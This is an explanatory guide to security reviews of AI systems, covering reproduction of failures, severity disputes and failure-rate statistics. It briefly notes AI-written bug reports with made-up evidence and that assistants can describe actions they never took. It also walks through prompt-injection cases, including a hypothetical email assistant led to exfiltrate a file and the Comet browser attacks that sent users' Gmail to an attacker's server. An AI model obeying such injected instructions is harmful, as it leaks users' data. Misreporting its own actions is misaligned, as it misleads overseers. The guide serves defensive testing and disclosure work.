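# How security reviews of AI systems should be conducted: reproducing failures, justifying severity and recording disagreement

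## What is a security review of an AI system, and who takes part in it?

In a security review of an AI system, someone outside the company responsible for the system examines whether an attacker could make it leak data, act against its users or stop working. Most of these systems are products built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. They include chatbots, coding tools, web browsers with an assistant in the sidebar, and agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email. The practice comes from software security, where outsiders and companies have had about thirty years to settle how one side reports a flaw and the other repairs it (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024).

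The vendor is the company that builds or runs the AI system. The reviewer is the person or body that examines it, whether or not the vendor asked for the review. A review produces findings, each consisting of the reviewer's conclusion that something in the system is insecure and the evidence for it.

Much of the argument over a finding concerns controls. The *security control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a control as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects a system and its information. Examples include a filter on outgoing messages, a permission check and a log that somebody reads. Whether a control is good enough depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes threat modeling as a risk assessment that covers both the attacking and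 the defending side. In the threat model, a reviewer records, for example, whether a failure requires the attacker to sit at the victim's keyboard or only to have the victim's email address.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that an AI system takes in as data and then acts on as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that gives a language model each candidate's CV and tells it to score the application. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application.

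Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent this by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that the database can never run the data. David C argues that language models offer no such separation, because the recruiter's instructions and the CV arrive as one run of text and the model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that vendors should aim to make it rarer and limit the damage. If he is right, a vendor can seldom close a finding of this kind by declaring the problem solved, and the two sides have to argue about how often the attack works and what it can reach.

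In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack that uses the user's own prompts to get round restrictions on what the model may produce. The user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or write the request in a code that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. NIST also recognises "direct" prompt injection, in which users themselves override the developer's instructions. It calls the CV kind "indirect", and the victim of that kind is often the user.

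### An invented example: the office email assistant

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells an assistant that reads a worker's incoming email and the company's shared files and answers questions about both. The vendor states that the assistant never sends data to outside addresses. In doing so, the vendor sets a security boundary, which is a limit it commits to defending.

A reviewer opens a trial account with an AI assistant and saves a file containing a test string, a random run of characters that occurs nowhere else. The reviewer then emails the account from an outside address. Below an ordinary greeting, the email contains an instruction for the assistant to find the file and open a web address on the reviewer's server, with the file's contents added to the end of the address. The reviewer asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. A few minutes later, the server logs a visit that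 includes the test string.

The attacker in this modest threat model is a stranger who can send email and run a web server, has no login, and wants the contents of company files. The string's arrival is strong evidence that data crossed the boundary, because nobody else had the string. A single arrival doesn't show how often the attack works, which part of the product let the data out, or whether the vendor had a control that failed or had none.

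### Kinds of review

Reviews differ in who starts them and how much the reviewer can see. At one end is the unsolicited bug report, in which a stranger notices a fault in a public product and writes to the vendor, having seen only what any customer can see. Many vendors publish a disclosure policy that sets out what such people may test and sometimes offers them some protection from prosecution. However, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no disclosure channel at 36% of 264 AI vendors.

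A bug bounty adds payment and stricter rules. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems alongside its existing one for security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers text from an attacker that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the behaviour recurs at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for some of them. Under rules like these, the email-assistant finding would qualify if the string leaked in six runs out of ten but not if it leaked in four, although an attacker who can send ten emails would probably succeed at least once at either rate.

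In a contracted penetration test, the vendor hires the attackers. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a real case similar to the invented one. Perplexity, an AI company, hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to test its Comet browser before launch. The testers began with a threat model that split the product into two zones, the user's own machine and Perplexity's servers, and looked for the assistant's tools that carried data between them. They then built five attacks that used malicious web pages. When the user asked the assistant to summarize the page, each attack sent the user's Gmail messages to a server standing in for the attacker's. In one attack, the page presented a fake anti-abuse check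 and told the assistant to copy text from a "detection page", which redirected to the user's inbox. The tests took place in April 2025, and Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026.

Some vendors go further and place outside assessors inside the company, with access close to an employee's. The widest review is a full audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as rigorous checking by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The auditor checks the developer's safety and security claims, compares its practices with relevant standards, and looks at the whole organisation. For the email assistant, the auditor would go beyond the test string and read the design of any outgoing filter, its logs, and the record of who decided that the vendor could say "never". The paper proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current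 practice at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which the paper describes as not yet feasible.

More access can improve a review, but it can also make the review less independent. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who give assessors non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An outsider with a trial account sees much less but is not bound by a contract.

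### The stages of a finding

The CERT Coordination Center, a body in the United States that mediates between people who find flaws and the companies that must repair them, sets out the usual course of events in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adapted from an international standard. In slightly finer steps, the email-assistant finding would go through the following:

1. Report. The reviewer writes up the email, the file, the settings and the server log, and sends them to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
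2. Triage. The vendor's staff decide whether the report is in scope and which team should have it. OpenAI, for one, may move a report between its safety and security programmes at this point.
3. Reproduction. An engineer who did not find the failure tries to obtain it again from the written record. CERT/CC calls the broader task validation, and gives it to the vendor and to the coordinator, if there is one.
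4. Severity rating. Somebody judges how bad the finding is, as a label or a number, and the rating largely fixes its place in the queue.
5. Fix. The vendor might retrain the model, stop the assistant from opening unknown web addresses, or issue a workaround while it prepares something better.
6. Retest. The reviewer checks that the failure no longer occurs. CERT/CC assigns this check to the person who reported the flaw.
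7. Publication. The reviewer, the vendor or the coordinator publishes an advisory. In coordinated disclosure the reviewer holds back until the vendor has had a fair chance to make the fix.

Many security findings in AI systems are not fixed. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* reports 2026 figures from the testing firm Cobalt, whose testers rated about one in three findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with roughly one in eight elsewhere. The resolution rate for AI tests was 38.4%, the lowest of any category Cobalt tracks, though it had nearly doubled in a year. Cobalt sells such tests and its data come from its own customers, so the figures only cover companies that pay for testing, and other companies may well do worse.

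CERT/CC's list has a further phase, deployment, in which users install the repaired version. Users of an AI product that runs on the vendor's servers usually have nothing to install, because the vendor changes the system and everyone has the new version at once. This helps safety but makes it harder to establish afterwards what the old version did.

### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

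Most bugs in conventional programs are repeatable: give the program the same input in the same state and it fails in the same way. A language model usually picks its words partly at random. For each possible next token i it calculates a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and then draws a token accordingly. T is a setting called temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token. The reviewer's email might therefore extract the file on one run and produce a harmless summary on the next.

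Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the top-scoring token, but commercial services can still give different outputs for the same prompt, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the main reason. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they go. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference that small can swap them, and everything after that token may change. Which requests share the batch depends on what other users are sending at that moment. A second cause, according to *Log Probability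 Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), is that successive requests may go to different processors.

Some models answer the same prompt much more consistently than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tested two Anthropic models by sending each prompt ten times at temperature zero. The answers were worded identically 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two differently worded answers can both leak a file, so these figures are a poor measure of how reliably an attack works. A reviewer has to measure that by counting how often the system fails.

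Tiny changes to the input can also change the result. One of the Comet attacks used a fake system warning with three accidental misspellings. When Trail of Bits corrected the spelling, the assistant recognized the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. An engineer who corrected the spelling before trying to reproduce the failure would not have been able to reproduce it.

The vendor can also change the system without telling anyone. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may put a new version of a model behind the same name. Cattell and colleagues point out that users generally cannot see which version they have and cannot reproduce a problem after the vendor has dealt with it. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If the vendor's engineer tries the reviewer's email two weeks later and the string stays where it is,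 the original finding may have been mistaken, the result may have differed by chance, or the product may have changed.

It can also be unclear where a failure lies. NIST observes that the organisations that train a model, host it and build applications on it are often different. In the email case, the model acted on a stranger's text, the surrounding software let it open any web address, and the customer's administrator may have switched on web access that the vendor turns off by default. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) argue that it may be impossible to prove which component caused a security failure in an AI system, and that this uncertainty makes it easier for each party to treat the problem as somebody else's. Limiting the system's privileges is a practical solution, at least in this example. David C recommends non-AI safeguards that limit what the system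 can do, and endorses the rule that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. An assistant built to that rule could not have fetched the file and sent it out while reading the reviewer's email, however the model interpreted the instructions.

### Where reviews break down

Even if the vendor answers the reviewer's report in good faith, the process can fail at reproduction. The engineer may send the same email five times without the string ever leaving, and the vendor then closes the case as unconfirmed. If the string does leave, the two sides may disagree about severity. The reviewer calls the finding critical because any stranger could read company files, while the vendor calls it low because the test account held nothing of value. Piao and colleagues list disputes over severity among the complaints that bug reporters repeatedly made in earlier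 studies.

The reviewer may also be unable to verify the vendor's controls. If the vendor replies that a filter already blocks outgoing data, a reviewer who has a server log but cannot see the filter cannot tell whether it exists, was switched off or missed this case. The two sides can still disagree after these problems are resolved, and AI has few procedures for settling such disputes. Conventional software has the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each known vulnerability a number, and MITRE, which manages the list, handles disputes over entries. Cattell and colleagues have proposed an independent panel to do a similar job for AI flaws.

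## What must a report contain so that others can reproduce the failure?

The vendor's engineer has only the report and its attachments to work from, and should be able to make the email assistant leak the test string again without asking the reviewer any questions. The core of the report is therefore a failing case, which is a recorded set of inputs, settings and outputs in which the system breaks a stated security property.

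### The parts of a failing case

The record for the invented email assistant might look like this. The hostile instruction itself would go to the vendor word for word in an attachment.

| Part | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Security property | The vendor's statement that the assistant never sends data to outside addresses, with a dated copy of the page it appears on |
| Model and product version | Model name and app build number from the settings page; server version "not shown" |
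| Date and time | 3 March 2026: request at 14:06 UTC, visit to the reviewer's server at 14:09 |
| Account and settings | New trial account with one user; web access on (the default is off); memory of past chats off |
| Full inputs | The email as a raw file with its headers, the text file, the reviewer's typed request, and any text the assistant's tools returned |
| Full outputs and logs | The whole summary, the actions listed on screen, the conversation's identifier, the server log |
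| Expected behaviour | The assistant summarises the email and sends nothing to an outside address |
| Observed behaviour | The assistant opened an address on the reviewer's server with the file's contents added to the end |
| Comparison run | Same account, file and request, with an ordinary link to the server in place of the instruction; the string did not arrive |
| Smallest failing case | An email containing only the instruction; the greeting and the rest of the inbox made no difference |
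| Marked data | A random string of 16 letters and digits, new for each run |

If the report doesn't state the security property, the engineer could reproduce the visit to the reviewer's server exactly and reply that the web access setting is meant to allow opening web addresses. If the report begins with the vendor's own statement of that property, the two sides at least agree on which promise they are testing. The entries for expected and observed behaviour then record what should have happened in a single run under that promise, and what did happen. Apple asks for both in its bug bounty guidelines, along with the name of the security or privacy mechanism that the attack bypassed.

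A report should give the time of each run and the settings used. Hosted models can change without notice, so the time is often a better guide to the version than anything on the settings page. The vendor can look up what was running at 14:06 on 3 March, which the reviewer usually can't do. An engineer who doesn't know that web access was on will probably test with the default settings, see no failure and close the case. Listing the settings also lets the vendor fairly reply that few customers turn web access on. The configuration can also affect the reward, as at Apple, which pays its full product rewards only for flaws that affect the latest public software in a standard configuration.

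The inputs include more than what the reviewer typed. When an assistant searches a folder or opens a web page, the returned text becomes part of the model's input and can change what it does next. The reviewer should save each page as the server delivered it, because the page may change. In the Comet attack, for example, the redirect was on a second page, so an engineer who had only the first could not have repeated the attack. Outputs should also be complete. A language model can describe an action it never took or omit one it did, so the server log is much better evidence than the assistant's own account.

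The comparison run repeats the case without the hostile input. If the string had also arrived when the email held only an ordinary link, the assistant would be leaking files whenever it processed a link, which is a different and worse fault. Comparison runs matter even more when the assistant might make the same mistake without hostile input, such as deleting a file. Because outputs vary by chance, the reviewer needs several runs with the hostile input and several without it.

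To find the smallest failing case, the reviewer removes one element at a time and reruns the case. The greeting can be dropped if the string still leaves without it. If turning off web access stops the string from leaving, the record should list web access as a necessary condition. This gives the engineer less to set up and a better idea of where to look for the fault. The reviewer should still send the original case, unedited, because small details can matter unexpectedly, as Trail of Bits found when it corrected three misspellings.

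Planting a random string in the test data lets a report show that information actually leaked. A language model asked for a confidential file can invent one with plausible salaries, and a reviewer who has never seen the real file can't tell the difference. But the model has almost no chance of inventing the right string, since 16 characters drawn from 62 letters and digits allow 62^16, or about 5 × 10^28, combinations. Using a new string for each run also identifies which run leaked, and the reviewer never has to handle anyone's real data. Apple's operating systems include a version of this called Target Flags. A researcher who claims to have taken control of the kernel, the core of the system, must prove it by capturing the flag there and supplying the code that captured it.

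### Two published formats

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. They noted which information each system explicitly requested, then built their own open-source form. The longest form, for MITRE's ATLAS database of attacks on AI systems, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's security bounty form had seven.

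Most of the systems recorded only the model's name or left further detail to free text. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that this was too little. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. To fix a flaw, the developer needs to know the model, the version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, which affects which laws apply.

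The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found before. People who send reports wanted a short form, and people who receive them wanted detail. The compromise was a form whose later questions depend on earlier answers. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

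- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions determine which fields the reporter sees next, so fields about attackers appear only when an attack is plausible. If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops the ordinary submission and directs them to the authorities, because possessing such evidence can be a crime.

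The form has up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Reproduction steps, evidence files, statistics from repeated runs and the session identifier (which a vendor can use to find its own logs) are all optional. A reporter can therefore complete the form without giving the vendor enough information to reproduce the failure. Even the paper's sample report is imprecise about the version, which it gives as "GPT-3.5-Turbo" although its description concerns weights extracted from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A reviewer who wants the failure to be reproducible should treat the optional fields as compulsory, and include the comparison run and the smallest failing case in the reproduction steps.

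FLARE-AI is also very new. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) launched it on 1 July as a demonstration, described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They plan for one report to reach every affected vendor, but so far the system delivers reports to only a few organisations. Its designers leave it to future research to determine whether it speeds up repairs.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers the reports that OpenAI sends when it finds flaws in other people's software. These reports typically contain a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and either reproduction steps or a proof of concept, which is a small working demonstration of the flaw. Where feasible, OpenAI adds a reproduction aid such as a Docker image, which packages a program with the files it needs, so that the recipient starts from the same state as the finder. Before a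 report leaves the company, a security engineer checks it for accuracy, reproducibility and quality. If an engineer found the flaw, a different engineer checks the report.

That check is the most useful part of the policy, and FLARE-AI has no equivalent. Finders can easily miss what they left out, such as a setting they changed weeks ago and forgot. An outside reviewer who works alone can get much of the benefit by giving the written record to a colleague with a new account and watching silently while the colleague tries to reproduce the failure.

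It is harder for a reviewer to supply a Docker image, because they can't package a model that runs only on the vendor's servers. The nearest substitute is a script that uploads the marked file, sends the email, makes the request and searches the server log for the string. OpenAI promises steps or a proof of concept only "where possible", and reserves the right to depart from the policy. A vendor should allow at least as much latitude to an outside reviewer with a trial account, who has fewer resources than a company with its own security engineers.

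### Why recipients ask for more proof

Much of the pressure comes from reports written by AI. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one sent to curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg is curl's lead developer. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and memory contents shown as evidence were made up.

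A report like that takes seconds to generate, but assessing one can take hours or days and usually occupies several of the seven people on curl's security team, as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). In January 2026 curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Stenberg had already tried several ways to deter such reports, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software. A form asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Reporters he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Eventually curl stopped paying for reports altogether.

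These measures targeted the reporters, whereas a requirement to reproduce the failure tests the claim itself, regardless of who or what wrote it. If the crash was invented, attempts to trigger it will fail. Stenberg's rule is that nobody should report a problem they have not reproduced.

Then the reports improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, as high a share as before AI tools became common. By October fabricated reports had almost disappeared. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg adds that every recent report had involved AI to some extent and that many came with good reproducers, the small programs that trigger a fault on demand. Writing a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two".

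Reproducers are now easy to produce, but they don't prove that a fault is a vulnerability. On 5 November 2026 an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' verdicts: five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested patch would have created the weakness it was meant to remove. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so a few of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier. Even so, most of the claims described real faults that were not security problems. This is the best evidence for putting the security property at the top of a report. A reviewer who shows that the email assistant opens a web address still has to show which security property this violates.

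Length is a lesser problem that reporters can easily fix. Stenberg complains of repetitive AI-written reports that run to hundreds of lines, and prefers a short opening paragraph written by a person, with the full record below it. Even good reports can overwhelm their readers when there are too many. Since 26 October curl has required reporters to file low- and medium-severity problems in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the volume of reports (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

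In June 2026 Apple capped how many security bug reports a researcher may have open at once and introduced a 30-day wait, though researchers can ask for a larger quota, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The cap blocked a report of at least one real flaw. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. It had filed only five reports that year when it hit the limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

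Accounts differ on what Apple turned away. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) describes a fault in the Mac's Screen Sharing feature that could expose protected data when an old form of password login was on. Apple later fixed it as CVE-2026-43760 and credited Bynario's founder and two other researchers. 9to5Mac mentions a chain of exploits that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. The founder put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Apple contacted Bynario after the *Financial Times* took up the story, but very few reviewers can get that kind of press attention.

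A cap on open reports is flawed because a working exploit and a hallucinated one each take up one place. Apple has a better rule for a different penalty. It may stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated invalid submissions, but it will still look at one that captures a Target Flag or comes with a fully packaged virtual copy of the operating system. For the cap, Ticong similarly proposes faster review based on reproducibility and the researcher's record. Reproducibility seems the fairer test because a newcomer can meet it.

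### Severe on paper: the EVMbench entries

Expert curators can also miss invalid findings. In February 2026 OpenAI and Paradigm, an investment firm, released EVMbench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). It contains 117 curated vulnerabilities from earlier audits (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such contracts, examined part of the dataset and found at least four entries labelled "high severity" whose exploits do not work.

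One entry described an attack that works only in older versions of Solidity, the language of these contracts. The attack relied on making a contract subtract a larger number from a smaller one. Before version 0.8, 3 − 5 wrapped round to 2^256 − 2, an enormous balance. The contract used a version later than 0.8, in which the same subtraction makes the whole transaction fail.

Another entry claimed that an attacker could drain the pool by calling a withdrawal function again before the first call had finished. The proof of concept showed that the recorded balance was out of date halfway through, but never showed the attacker with more money. The contract still subtracts every withdrawal, and if the total exceeds what the attacker owns, the whole transaction reverts. In the email case, the equivalent mistake would be to report that the assistant had drafted a web address containing the string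 without checking whether the server received the string.

Checks already in the code block the remaining two attacks. In one, an attacker would reuse a signed payment voucher on a second network, but the signature covers the network's identity. In the other, an attacker would cancel an order twice to get a double refund, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second cancellation fails.

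OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check these four points against the code. It picked the newest audits, which the models were least likely to have memorised, so the four errors are weak evidence of the error rate in the rest of the benchmark. They do affect AI tools' scores, because a tool gains credit for repeating one of these false findings and loses credit for correctly ignoring it. OpenZeppelin wants every entry to include a valid, reproducible proof of concept. Running each attack to the end against the contract as compiled would have exposed all four errors.

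### When the reviewer cannot supply the proof

Strict requirements favour reviewers with time, skill and access. An employee who uses the email assistant at work can't see which tools it called and probably can't open a second account. They may notice a leak only because a stranger's document turns up in an answer. If the vendor requires every entry in the table, it will probably never hear about the leak.

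Reviewers can't send logs that the vendor doesn't show them, and they shouldn't have to identify the cause of a failure. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that an outsider could know whether training data or hidden instructions had triggered a failure in a closed system, and they suggested making the report fields about causes optional. A vendor should ask only for what the reviewer could have observed, and accept "not shown" as a complete answer.

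The case for including full outputs is weaker when they contain real users' data. A reviewer can usually demonstrate a leak between customers by opening two accounts, planting a marked string in one and trying to retrieve it from the other. This is also better evidence than a stranger's document, because the reviewer knows exactly what was in each account. If a reviewer comes across real data by accident, they should look no further, record the time and the conversation's identifier, and leave the vendor to confirm the leak from its own logs. The requirement for full outputs also cannot apply where it is illegal to hold the evidence, as with child abuse material.

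A vendor can avoid much of the remaining difficulty by requiring little evidence before reading a report and much more before confirming the finding. The employee's two-line message is enough to start a search of the logs, but not to establish a vulnerability or earn a bounty. Requiring little evidence lets in more worthless reports, and curl's experience suggests that even well-evidenced ones can exhaust a small team. Scripts help because a vendor can run them automatically on an isolated test account before a person reads anything. According to The Decoder, Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told the *Financial Times* that bounty programmes have moved from finding vulnerabilities to validating them "at machine speed".

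A vendor that demands this much proof should make it possible for reviewers to supply it. It should show users a version identifier that changes whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. It should also give each conversation an identifier that its staff can use to find the logs, and keep those logs until the case closes. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for similar features, such as a link that the product generates automatically. These steps take the vendor little effort, and reviewers cannot make up for their absence.

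Reviewers also need a test account with default settings and no access to real customers' data. The vendor could plant marked strings where no outsider should be able to read them, as Apple does with its flags, and a reviewer who retrieved one would settle the question of impact. Reviewers also need permission to test, since planting data and attacking accounts can look like a crime. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced that 34 authors were calling on AI developers to adopt a new standard of protection for independent researchers.

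The vendor's reply should meet the same standard as the report. If the engineer could not reproduce the failure, the reply should state the version, account settings and inputs used, the date, the number of attempts and the outputs. The reviewer can then see, for example, that the engineer tested with web access off. A reviewer who is told only "could not reproduce" has to guess why, and usually sends the same report again.

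## How often must a failure recur before it counts as reproduced?

A failure counts as reproduced if it recurs once, provided that the engineer worked from the written record and the evidence is clear. An unsuccessful attempt shows much less, because the system's outputs vary by chance. A report that the failure did not recur is weak evidence unless it states how many times the engineer tried.

### The email assistant in fifty runs

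Suppose the reviewer sends the hostile email 50 times, each time in a new session with a new marked string, and the server receives the string in three of the runs. The failure rate, meaning the share of repeated runs in which the failure occurs, is 3/50 or 6%. Another 50 runs could easily produce one leak or five, so the reviewer should also give a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments like this one. The Wilson interval works well for small counts. If p is the observed rate in n runs and z is 1.96, its two ends are

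(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three leaks in 50 runs, this gives about 2% to 16%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.6% to 12.6%, which includes impossible negative failure rates.

The vendor's engineer now tries the email ten times. If each run independently has a chance p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. With p at 6% and ten runs, that is 0.94^10, or about 54%. Even a careful engineer with an accurate report is therefore more likely than not to see no failures. An attacker has the same odds on each try but can usually keep trying.

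| True failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Attacker's chance of success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 63% |
| 2% | 82% | 149 | 87% |
| 6% | 54% | 49 | 99.8% |
| 16% | 17% | 18 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | over 99.9% |

An engineer who relies on the reviewer's 6% estimate alone should plan 49 runs. The interval goes down to 2%, though, so about 150 would be safer.

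The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when none of n runs fails. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n when n is large. Ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, so they do not contradict the reviewer. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

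In the reviewer's original record, the visit to the server came three minutes after the request. At that pace, 300 runs would take 15 hours one after another, or an hour and a half across ten test accounts. An engineer who stops watching the server after one minute will count a run as clean even if the string leaves two minutes later.

Clean runs after a fix need the same caution. Suppose the string leaked in three of 50 runs before the fix and in none of 50 afterwards. If the fix did nothing, the chance that all three leaks would fall in the first 50 of the 100 runs is about one in eight. With 300 clean runs after the fix, that chance falls to about one in 360.

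### How many runs do evaluators use?

Most evaluations of AI agents use far fewer runs than this, typically one per task, according to Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of 500 programming tasks, repeating the whole set ten times for each combination of model, software and temperature. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single pass they picked, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. They calculate that detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine passes, and detecting one point takes about 36.

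One agent succeeded on 34.4% of attempts on average. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. These figures are for ordinary programming work, but a dispute over an attack can depend on the same gap, because the attacker needs only one success in five attempts, while a vendor who accepts only consistent failures requires all five.

Other work has found similar variation:

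- *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. The developers had deliberately chosen a middling model that would show variation.
- In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Google's Gemini scored 0.10 on its first two runs of an expenses task and 0.70 on the third.
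- Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one data-analysis task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Security evaluators tend to repeat their tests more often, although practice varies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attempted each attack 25 times in the repeated trials described in its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an Anthropic model ten attempts at each of two simulated networks and reported six successes on one and three on the other, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Three successes in ten attempts give a Wilson interval of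 about 11% to 60%, which is too wide to estimate the success rate well, but they are ample proof that the model can do the task.

*Decision Hijacking* (2026) tests prompt injection against Jev, a system that assigns a probability to each action an agent might take. Each case consists of five calls, and one measure counts an attack as successful only if at least three of them choose the attacker's action. An attack that works 6% of the time would meet that threshold in about one of every 500 sets of five calls. Reviewers would do better to use the average frequency of success, which the paper also reports, because it reflects rare failures.

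The last column of this table gives the highest failure rate that each number of runs would leave open if every run were clean.

| Evaluation | Runs per case | 95% upper bound after all clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentLens*; *Decision Hijacking* | 5 | 45% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues; AISI's networks, as reported by ARY News | 10 | 26% |
| CAISI | 25 | 11% |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 52 | 6% |

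Fewer runs can be enough to show what a model usually does. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests were refused under some combinations and fully or partly complied with under others. For one of the models, a single answer still matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and ten when mixing temperatures. So few runs would usually miss the email leak, because the assistant usually keeps the file where it is.

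Some of the variation Larsen measured came from the AI judge that labelled the answers. At temperature zero, judging errors accounted for at least nine of one model's 81 verdict changes. The marked string avoids this problem because the server either received it or did not.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that runs are independent. Suppose instead that the assistant leaks on every run in six accounts out of 100 and never in the other 94, because their settings differ. The average rate is still 6%, but 50 runs in one account would show either 50 leaks or none. An attacker who sent 100 emails to one worker would gain no more than by sending one, whereas an attacker who sent one email to each of 100 workers could expect about six files.

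CAISI's figures show this kind of clustering. Its five types of attack succeeded 57% of the time on average in one attempt, and 80% within 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 would be practically certain, so some of the attacks must have had a much lower chance than the average. *LaCache* (2026), which concerns systems that reuse a model's stored answers, offers only weak support for the formula. It predicts that one attack will succeed 4.1% of the time in ten tries, and its simulation gives 4.25%. However, the simulation draws each try independently, so it checks the algebra but not whether real attempts are independent.

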